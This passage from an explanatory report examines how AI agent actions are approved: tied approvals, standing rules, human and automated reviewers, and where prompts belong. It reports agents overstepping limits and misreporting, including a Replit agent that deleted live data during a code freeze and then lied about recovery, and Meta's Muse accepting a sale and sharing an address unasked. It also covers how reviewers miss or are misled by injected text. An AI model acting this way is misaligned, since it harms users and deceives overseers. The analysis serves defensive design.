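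An approval can also become outdated before it is used. Suppose the employee approves an email on Monday, but the mail server is down and the assistant doesn't send it until Thursday. On Wednesday, the customer phones to say that somebody has broken into her new email account. Nobody has changed the order or the account yet, so comparing the records would not reveal the break-in. An expiry time reduces this risk by limiting how long an approval can be used. UT Austin's sample approval lasts 15 minutes.

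Finally, each approval should permit only one action. For example, the employee approves a £45 refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation is lost. The harness treats the call as failed and repeats it, so the customer receives £90.

### Prepare, then commit

Prepare-then-commit is a procedure for enforcing these conditions. The harness builds the whole request first, without running it. For the corrected address, it might look like this:

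```json
{
  "operation": "update_address",
  "order": "1182",
  "new_address": "14 Mill Lane",
  "address_source": "ticket 61",
  "credential": "support session, orders:write",
  "expected_state": {
    "address": "41 Mill Lane",
    "dispatched": false
  }
}
```

The last field holds the facts about the order that the decision relies on. Call the request r and these facts s. The procedure then has seven steps:

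1. The harness rejects any request that nobody could validly approve, such as one with a missing field, an order number that doesn't exist or an operation the shop has banned.
2. It computes a hash of the request and the state together, h = H(r, s).
3. It shows r and s to the employee.
4. If she approves, it stores h together with her identity, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that works only once.
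5. When the assistant is ready to act, the harness takes the request it is about to send, r′, and reads the current state, s′.
6. It continues only if H(r′, s′) = h, the expiry time hasn't passed and the nonce is unused.
7. It marks the nonce as used, sends the request and writes a receipt.

UT Austin's version hashes the request and then tests each expected fact separately. This blocks the same actions and also shows which fact changed.

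The order of operations in the last step affects what goes wrong if the harness crashes. If it marks the nonce as used first and then crashes, the refund may never go out and the employee has to approve it again. If it sends the request first and crashes before marking the nonce, the refund could go out twice, which is usually worse.

The model can't do these checks, because text it has read could cause it to report that nothing has changed. It also shouldn't write the description the employee reads. The hash proves that the harness runs the request it stored, but if the box displayed the model's summary of that request, she may have approved something different. A box that cuts off a long email after ten lines has a similar problem, since the hash also covers the lines she couldn't see.

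The receipt records who approved the action, which credential the harness used and what the service reports having done. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. UT Austin gives the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform. In July 2025, the agent ran a destructive change on a live database although its user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, then falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. The user had never seen the exact change before it ran, so a receipt would have had no approval to record.

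### When the order changes after the review

Suppose the assistant prepares the address change at 14:00 and the employee approves it at 14:03. The assistant has other tickets to finish and gets to the change at 14:08.

| | When the employee approved | When the assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| Requested address | 14 Mill Lane | 14 Mill Lane |
| Address on the order | 41 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road |
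| Dispatched | No | No |
| Approval | Valid until 14:18, unused | Valid until 14:18, unused |

At 14:05 the customer rang and asked a different employee to send the parcel to her office at 9 Station Road. Without a recheck, the assistant would overwrite the office address with her home address, and the parcel would go there while she was at work. The first employee approved replacing a typing error, but the assistant would now be replacing the customer's latest instruction, even though the action, data, credential and source match those in the box and the approval is only five minutes old.

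With the recheck, s′ contains 9 Station Road, so the hashes differ and the harness stops. UT Austin recommends then preparing a new request that includes the reason for the failure and the state the harness found. The employee would see a proposal to change 9 Station Road to 14 Mill Lane, and would presumably decline it. If she has gone home, the change has to wait, because her absence doesn't count as approval.

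The developer has to decide which facts belong in s. If s includes the whole order record, a new packing note will needlessly void the approval. If s omits the dispatch status, the assistant may correct the address on a parcel that has already left and wrongly tell the customer it is on its way to the right house. The same test helps here, since the dispatch would have changed the employee's answer and a packing note wouldn't have.

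Deciding what an approval should cover is harder for batches. In a UT Austin exercise, a tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. If the approval is tied to a single hash of the score file, the change voids it for all 120. With one hash per student, the tool could still publish the other 119 grades, but the approver didn't quite agree to publish an incomplete set. The approval request would have to state whether partial release is acceptable.

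The recheck also leaves a small gap, because the order could change after the harness reads it and before the service saves the new address. The order service can close the gap by accepting conditional updates, such as "save 14 Mill Lane only if the address is still 41 Mill Lane". The service then compares and saves in one operation.

### Permission and presence

A stored approval includes the approver's identity, which the harness usually takes from a token. The token can show that the employee signed in and granted a scope at some point, but not that she is at her desk now. In WorkOS's example, a deletion ran on a three-hour-old grant. The token had the right scope, but the scope had no bearing on whether anyone was watching when the deletion ran.

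An OAuth extension called RFC 9470 deals with presence. The service can refuse a call because the sign-in behind the token is too old or too weak, as Bertocci and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Step-up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (2023), a draft of the standard. It replies with error 401 and the code `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can add `max_age`, the longest acceptable time in seconds since the user actively signed in, and `acr_values`, which lists acceptable ways of signing in. The client sends the user back to the authorisation server, she signs in again, and the client repeats the call with a new token. The service accepts the call if

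current time − auth_time ≤ max_age,

where auth_time is the moment of the sign-in.

Suppose the employee signs in at 9:00, the client renews her token at 14:30, and the assistant tries to pay a refund at 15:00. The token is half an hour old, but its auth_time is still 9:00, or 21,600 seconds ago, because renewing a token doesn't change auth_time. If the shop sets max_age to 300 for refunds, the service refuses and the employee has to sign in again. The client can keep the older token for ordinary lookups. Bertocci and Campbell note that this may suit a client better than replacing the older token, because using the new, short-lived one for routine work would lead to frequent prompts.

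MCP had not adopted RFC 9470 as of September 2026. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) reports that the protocol's list of supported standards omits the RFC and that none of the RFC's terms appear in the authorisation rules. The step-up authorisation flow that Model Context Protocol describes handles only missing scopes. WorkOS considers this a defensible choice by maintainers who wanted to keep authorisation simple, but says it matters more as agents do more destructive work. It also warns against confusing a refusal for a missing scope with a refusal because nobody has signed in recently. If a service invents its own error for the second case and the client treats it as a missing scope, the agent ends up with more permission because the user hadn't signed in recently.

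MCP's URL mode elicitation lets a server pause a call and send the user to a web page. The server has to verify that the person who opens the page is the user whose call it paused. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and send the link to somebody else, who might complete it believing it was their own. WorkOS suggests building on this kind of page, with an approval tied to the user, a hash of the exact operation and a fresh sign-in. The shop would have to implement the sign-in check itself.

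An approval must still meet the other conditions when the user is present. An employee who signed in two minutes ago to read a ticket has not agreed to a refund by signing in. If the assistant can operate her browser, where her password is saved, it might also be able to sign in for her. Using `acr_values` to require a sign-in method that needs her to touch a physical key could help prevent this.

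### Standing rules as sets

A standing rule is a stored approval that lets later matching actions run without asking the user again. It usually has no expiry or single-use limit, because the user wants to stop answering the same question.

Let S be the set of calls that the harness runs without asking at the start, and let M(r) be the set of calls that match a rule r. After the user has accepted n rules, the calls that run without asking are

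U = S ∪ M(r₁) ∪ M(r₂) ∪ … ∪ M(rₙ).

The user typically creates a rule while looking at a single call, but she approves every member of M(r), including calls that nobody has thought of yet. If V is the set of calls she would and could approve after seeing the details, the rule is a valid approval only if

M(r) ⊆ V.

For the shop's assistant, four possible rules differ greatly in how easily someone could check this.

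| Always allow | What the rule adds | A call the employee would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order`, now that it can't save addresses | Order lookups | A lookup of a colleague's purchases |
| `send_email`, if the order record goes to the address on its account | Replies to customers about their own orders | A reply with a false delivery date |
| `send_email` | Any message to anyone | An order history sent to a stranger |
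| Any command that begins with `python` | Whatever a Python program can do on that computer | Deletion of the working folder |

Even the first two rules cover some cases outside V, but the harm from those cases is fairly small. The second rule is safer than the third because it fixes the source of the address, which the employee would otherwise have to check each time. A developer can also bring back an expiry date by having a rule lapse at the end of the day or the task.

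U contains individual calls, so two rules that are each acceptable can together allow a semantic privilege escalation. For example, if one rule lets an agent read every order and another lets it write to a page that the shop shares with its courier, the agent can copy every order onto that page.

Many rules in use are close to the bottom row of the table. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules practically the same as allowing everything.

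Anthropic doesn't specify what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, about 97% of the people who had made a rule had one that allowed almost anything. If they refer only to people with a rule, about half of those people had one that broad, or 24% of all active users. Either share would be high, but the figures cover one company's coding tool, whose users may be more willing to take this risk than a shop would be.

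According to Anthropic, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they take effect again as soon as she switches to another mode, possibly months after she has forgotten them.

The user may not have chosen how broad the rule is, because some harnesses propose a rule based on what the agent is trying to do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Approval to Abuse* that untrusted content can influence how broad a permission an agent requests. A proposed rule therefore needs the same scrutiny as an address from a ticket. The harness could help by showing a few other calls the rule would allow, such as a deletion, next to the one the user is reviewing.

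### The keyboard and the "Always" permission

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, based on his screenshots, gives the listed price as CA$15. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, sent him Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left without the keyboard. Robb learned of the arrangement only afterwards.

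He first objected that he had never approved any of it. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he went through the records with Meta's staff and then added that Muse had asked during setup for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask before accepting a particular offer.

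Meta first said that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Mint reports that Meta later said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

Meta and Robb could both be right. If the rule matched every message to a Marketplace buyer, then M(r) included "yes, I'll take that price", because people accept offers on Marketplace by sending messages, and the software did what the setting allowed. But Robb seems to have understood the rule as covering replies to questions, and nothing in the reports suggests that the prompt stated that the rule could also commit him to a sale. By the test for standing rules, his click validly approved the replies but not the deal.

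The address is less clear-cut. Robb had supplied it for pickups, and a buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go, but Robb had not decided which buyer should get it, or when. "Yep I'm here!" failed for a different reason, because it made a claim nobody had checked. A harness that rechecked the state before sending would have had to ask Robb whether he was at home.

Muse also made a mistake that the permission doesn't explain. On another item, it suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Meta acknowledged the error. Software outside the model could easily enforce a minimum price by checking any offer against it before the message is sent.

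Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse promised that it would. Like the code freeze on Replit, this was an instruction to the model, and the "Always" permission would still let the next message through. A better fix would split the permission according to what a message does. Muse could keep answering questions about the keyboard without asking Robb, but the harness would hold any message that accepted an offer or contained the address until he had approved that buyer, price and time.

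## How well people and automated reviewers catch crossings

Holding a message for approval helps only if the reviewer notices when it shouldn't be sent. Human and automated reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a crossing that the reviewer approves, and a false block is an authorised action that the reviewer refuses. Both rates matter because a reviewer can reduce either one to zero by approving or refusing everything.

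### Permission prompts before agents

Android phones used to list an app's permissions on a screen just before installing it. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and two others. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of a warning depends heavily on its design.

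Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to a prompt that keeps appearing. It has more chances to develop with agents. An Android user saw one screen per app, but according to Anthropic, a coding agent can ask a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The shop's employee might approve 60 ordinary emails before the assistant proposes one to a stranger's address.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

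In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of human reviewers with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

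The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

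Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers suggests habituation, but it could also reflect differences between the two groups, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the timing depended on how quickly testers worked, those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

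With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The test environment is a bigger concern, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and approving was the quickest way to continue. Someone reviewing a command on her company's live database might read it more carefully.

The dangers were also obvious, which probably suits a classifier that looks for a list of dangerous operations. An email that sends an order history to the wrong address looks much like any other email, and the study doesn't show how well either the testers or the classifier would catch it. It also doesn't report false blocks for either. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the same article that announced it as the new default. The article doesn't list the commands.

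The gap is large enough that these limits probably don't reverse it when the dangers are obvious and people are clicking through many prompts. But because of these limits, we can't tell how someone reviewing carefully would compare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why approval rates don't measure accuracy

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same article; an earlier article put the figure at 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. These rates don't measure how often users' decisions were right, so they don't show that people are careless with commands or careful with plans.

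Suppose a share d of requests is dangerous, and a reviewer approves a share m of the dangerous requests and refuses a share f of the safe ones. Then

approval rate = d·m + (1 − d)·(1 − f).

If 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30 and has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random also has an approval rate of 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its study of testers.

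The 39% has the same problem, and users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan may solve the wrong problem or leave out a step. The figure does show that users are willing to refuse something. They may read plans more closely than commands, or plans may need correcting more often.

An approval may not show what the user wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A harness that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would allow actions the user may not want.

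### How auto mode's classifier decides

The classifier follows fixed instructions and a policy that users can adjust. The version Anthropic described in March 2026 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness hides both tool results and the agent's own explanations, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Otherwise, an agent could mislead the classifier by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

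Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. It did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action does, not just how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. It should treat joined commands as one action.

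The classifier first checks the action against its block rules, then looks for an exception, and then checks what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own does not count as authorised.

The review has up to two stages. The first is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers only yes or no. Most actions pass at this point. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about the same input before deciding. This saves time and money on routine actions and lets the second stage overrule needless blocks.

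| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On ordinary actions, the second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to about 40. But it also releases some dangerous actions the first stage caught, so the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubles.

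The 17% is a much rougher estimate than the 0.4%, because it represents about nine misses. If a classifier misses k of n cases, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for its true miss rate is

(p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n).

For k = 9 and n = 52, this gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of overeager actions the classifier might miss.

Even that range assumes that the 52 cases are a fair sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any crossing that nobody noticed. The first-stage figure also doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

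### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The force-push involved the same pull request, but the user had never agreed to overwrite anything. The classifier can also treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the next one.

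The shop employee might write "sort out the email problem on ticket 57", and the assistant then proposes sending the customer's order history to the new address. A classifier could detect that personal data is about to leave the shop and still allow the transfer because the employee mentioned the ticket and the email.

Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It regards the 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

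Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the March figures describe an older version. In August, Anthropic reported one round of changes. The outside company Apollo Research had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

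### The comparison of real sessions

A test environment can't show what happens in ordinary use, so Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety pipeline and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was also a gap at every other severity level.

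The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 10/160 = 6.3% and 10/420 = 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more actions that might trigger a flag without causing serious harm. The bias could also go the other way.

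Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions on high-stakes infrastructure, and anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval where serious harm was most likely. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The comparison is consistent with the study of testers, but it's weaker evidence that auto mode itself reduced the harm.

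### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer that considers only requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, which is more than Anthropic's classifier sees. It can also make read-only checks, so it could find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it. But text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. In the test by He and colleagues, Codex's reviewer accepted another agent's message as the user's approval.

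*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures from April. In its illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer's overall approval rate for such requests was 99.1%, higher than the human approval rate for Claude Code, but this doesn't measure its accuracy either.

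On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that ran an outsider's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. It falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

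### Independent tests of people

Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each decide on six unsafe and six harmless requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

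Four groups of 20 saw different approval prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

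People caught more unsafe requests when they had more information, but they decided more slowly and wrongly blocked slightly more safe requests. It's less clear that organising the information helped. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert. An employee who gets one bad email in a week of good ones has much less reason to be alert, so she may catch a smaller share than the volunteers did.

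In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. People who first wrote standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them.

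Some of these approvals may have been valid, because users can agree to actions they didn't request. Of the people deciding on every action, 88% allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, their approval rate falls to 32.4%. But 35.3% also let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require, which is harder to explain as a helpful extra.

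### Independent tests of automated reviewers

When Anthropic published its August results, Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of its claims about prompt injection. Other researchers have tested how auto mode handles vague requests and hidden effects.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately difficult requests. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel her stale job, but other people have jobs with similar names. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%).

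Fifty-one of those 115 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, for example, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The classifier checked 91 unsafe actions and let through 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (31.9%).

Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. Their simulated systems also kept live records in project files, which probably raised the overall miss rate. Still, the results show a weakness in the design. The classifier often detected commands that affected many targets, but it couldn't check who owned a single job because the harness hides tool results from it.

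*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when an instruction appeared in the user's message. A reviewer should give weight to what the user asks for, so it is important that text in the user's position really comes from the user.

Even a careful reviewer sometimes can't tell from a command's text what it will do. The command `make clean && make` normally removes old build files and recompiles a program, but the project's own files define what it does. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it removes only build files in one project but deletes the source code in another. People face this problem too. Among 290 reports of file damage by agents, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 31 in which an approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

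Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command. They also built a reviewer, Caper, which runs the command in an isolated container, records what changes, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. Without the record of changes, Caper's model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the record, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

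Auto mode left harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container. It could test a script that edits the shop's files, but not an email to a customer, which would have to stay blocked until after the review.

### Adding a person to an automated reviewer

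Adding a human reviewer to an automated one may help only slightly. In the study of 1,053 testers, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

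Those testers also had to review all the routine prompts, and might have paid more attention if the classifier had handled them. Yan tested this kind of arrangement, using a model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to a person. Participants still approved those seven 46.1% of the time, slightly more often than people who decided on all 18.

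The prompts in Yan's study described each action in the same words for every group and didn't recommend an answer. People might have decided differently if the prompt had also told them that the action wasn't part of the assigned task.

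## Where approval should sit

Reviewers sometimes approve trust-boundary crossings even when the harness shows them the crossing, so it matters which steps the harness shows and how many. A harness could require a person's approval for every tool call, every write, only irreversible actions, or each trust-boundary crossing. It could also require approval of a plan before work begins, or let an automated reviewer decide and involve a person only when the reviewer can't.

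### A 20-step task

The shop's employee tells the assistant to deal with the open tickets. In this version of the example, the contractor's administrator key is still in the working folder. The authorisation server grants extra scopes without showing a consent page, so any approval prompt has to come from the harness. The assistant takes 20 steps.

| Number of steps | What the assistant does | Can staff reverse it? | Does it need permission the task didn't give? |
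|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Reads tickets, orders and files within its scope | Nothing to reverse | No |
| 1 | Obtains the scope `orders:write` | Yes, by revoking it | Yes |
| 3 | Corrects details on orders that haven't shipped | Yes | Only the permission to use that scope |
| 1 | Exports all customer records to a file, using the administrator key | Yes, by deleting the file | Yes |
| 1 | Emails one customer's order history to an address from a ticket | No | Yes |

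The export is reversible only because the file stays on the shop's own storage and nobody has opened it yet. If someone entitled to approve `orders:write` for this work does so, the three corrections are ordinary edits. Otherwise, they are part of the same crossing as the grant. The three crossings to catch are therefore the grant, the export and the email.

### The six placements

| When the harness asks a person | Prompts | Crossings that nobody approves |
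|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 20 | None |
| Every write | 6 | None, if the harness counts the export as a write |
| Irreversible actions only | 1 | The grant and the export |
| Each crossing | 3 | None, if the harness recognises all three |
| The plan at the outset | 1 | The export and the email |
| When an automated reviewer gets stuck | Usually 0 | Any that the reviewer wrongly allows |

If a person must approve **every tool call**, nobody has to classify calls in advance. This would have caught the `get_order` call that secretly saved an address. The Model Context Protocol specification comes closest to defending this placement. It says a human should always be able to deny tool calls, although a stop button might satisfy that too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15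 ask for approval while the agent runs, most of them for single commands or calls.

In the trace, 14 of the 20 prompts would be about harmless reads. To judge the other six, the employee would have to remember what the assistant had already done and what it was trying to do. Current interfaces don't support this, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Many people stop trying to judge the prompts. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and the alternative was often hundreds of prompts per session.

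Chi would require approval for **every write**, and makes a good argument against exempting agents that have behaved well. An agent that has sent invoices correctly for a month may read a planted instruction tomorrow, so its record is a poor guide to what it will read next. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) also requires approval for every write and lets the agent read and draft freely. Both sources come from software vendors, and neither tests its position.

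The rule produces six prompts: one for the grant, three for the corrections, one for the export and one for the email. Chi recommends combining similar writes, so that 217 emails produce one prompt with the recipient list and a few samples. Combining the three corrections would reduce the six prompts to four. But if the harness classifies tools by the verbs in their names, it may treat `export_customers` as a read and allow the largest crossing without a prompt. The rule also produces no prompt when the crossing really is a read, as with the program files on the Medicare server.

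One view is that people should approve **only irreversible actions**, because staff can repair other mistakes later. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts and keys that software uses, argues that approving every MCP action gives false confidence and that approval belongs on high-impact actions that are hard to reverse. UT Austin's lecture sorts actions into tiers. Reversible local edits run automatically, emails and published grades need a person's exact approval, and destructive actions such as deleting data need two people or an emergency procedure.

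The only approval prompt in the trace is for the email. When it appears, the assistant already has write access to every order and has copied every customer's record into a file, and the prompt mentions neither. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also proposes counting impact as well as reversibility. That could add an approval prompt for the export of customer records, but only if someone had first rated the export as high-impact.

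Field Journal's *Human Approvals for Agents*, an unsigned essay, recommends approval when an agent crosses from one authority domain to another. Its examples are similar to those in this trace and include broader credentials and retrieved text that turns into an outbound action. It also recommends approval before irreversible effects and when the agent is uncertain. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) doesn't rely on crossings alone either. It recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

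The harness requests approval three times. It can detect the grant by comparing the new token's scopes with the old ones, and the export by checking whether the credential belongs to the session. To detect the problem with the email, it needs a record of where the address came from.

Wang and colleagues note that Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan before it starts. In Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), users can edit the plan and must still approve consequential actions. At the start of a task, the user is thinking about what she wants, and no work is lost if she changes the approach.

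A good plan might include correcting delivery details and the need for `orders:write`, which would cover the grant. It couldn't include the email's recipient, because nobody has opened the tickets yet, and it probably wouldn't mention a key that the assistant hasn't found. The harness could hold every step that departs from the plan, but then it would prompt for approval three times, for the key, the export and the email. A plan can also make people too trusting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that people relied on the agent even more when they saw its overall process instead of each step.

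Checking only at the end of a task seems no better. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation along the way with confirmation only at the end, in an experiment with 48 people. Checking along the way reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results cover speed and preference, not how many crossings people caught.

Anthropic argues that automated review with a human fallback suits most Claude Code users because its classifier doesn't tire. In one long session at the company, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in use for training. Claude Code's auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

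In the trace, the employee might see no prompts at all. If the reviewer blocked all three crossings and the assistant found other ways to help the customers, this would be the best outcome of the six. But the fallback depends on blocks, so it can't alert anyone to a crossing that the reviewer allowed. If the reviewer missed each crossing independently with the 17% probability that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, the chance of missing at least one would be

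1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 43%.

That is only an illustration, because the 17% is a rough figure from coding work.

### The argument for asking at crossings

The case for the fourth placement has three premises:

1. A person's judgement adds most where the user's intent or somebody's consent is missing.
2. People pay less attention as prompts multiply.
3. New authority makes many later actions possible, so one decision about it can do the work of many.

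If all three hold, a harness should ask at crossings and leave most other steps alone.

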